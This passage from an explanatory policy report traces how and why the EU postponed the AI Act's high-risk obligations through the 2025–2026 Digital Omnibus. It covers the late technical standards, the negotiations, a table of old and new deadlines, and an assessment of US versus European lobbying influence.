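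The Commission kept to Regnier's answer for the models but abandoned it for high-risk systems after four and a half months. Virkkunen had already said in June that the Commission shouldn't rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, wrote in August that the uncertainty had left companies in "regulatory limbo" and given opponents of the rules a chance to lobby for more changes. Draghi joined the calls for delay in September.

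On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission cited slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt. In the proposal itself, the Commission put more weight on technical standards.

### What the late standards had to do with it

The Act leaves the details of the high-risk duties to technical standards. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these by April 2025, but the standards were late. If a company follows an official EU standard, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without a standard, a small maker of hiring software would have to decide for itself what the law required, and might have to redo its compliance work when the standard appeared.

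This is the strongest case for the delay, and even some opponents of weakening the Act accepted it. IAPP's opinion article said a few more months for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative", but called a long-term suspension a major strategic error. CEPA said countries needed time to set up their supervisory authorities, but warned that a delay would look like a concession to industry unless it came with visible progress.

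The Commission's first version made the dates depend on the standards. Companies would have had six months to comply for the listed high-risk uses, and twelve for regulated products, after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available. If it had confirmed this on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules for hiring software would have applied from 1 September. The proposal also set a final date in case the standards never came. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) summarised this as a delay of at most 16 months.

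Company employees do much of the work on technical standards, so under that design they could have postponed their own employers' duties by working slowly. The design also left everyone else without a date to plan for. The amendment now in force uses fixed dates instead.

CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the package. Civil society groups called it the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". *What is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push* (Jahangir, 2025) contrasted that charge with the Commission's claim that it was making the laws workable. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch told Euronews that someone could be refused a loan without knowing that a biased model was the reason. Much of the anger was about the proposed changes to the GDPR, which the delay in AI standards does not explain.

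### How long the postponements are

Lawfare expected the political urgency to produce decisive action in 2026, and it did, though only just in time. The Parliament and the Council had both accepted the postponement before their talks on 28 April. Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that the talks still ended without a deal after 12 hours, because the two sides disagreed about how the Act should overlap with the EU's laws on particular products. Without a deal, the original high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August, which neither side wanted.

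EU legislators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, which acknowledged the need for supporting standards, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sets out the new dates.

| Duties | Original date | Date now | Postponement |
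|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Models on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |

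The chief executives had asked for a 24-month delay to all the deadlines. They got 16 months for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses, 12 months for products such as medical devices, and no delay for the models.

This pattern suggests that the delay was not mainly a concession to Washington. The loudest complaints from American developers in 2025 were about the model rules, which stayed on schedule. Since August 2025, the documentation and copyright duties have applied to new models, and the extra safety duties to those with systemic risk. The postponed high-risk duties fall on American companies, but also on European banks, employers and manufacturers, whose chief executives had openly asked for the delay. US pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to listen to them. No public document settles whether it did, and the late standards and European lobbying would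 probably have been enough to cause the delay.
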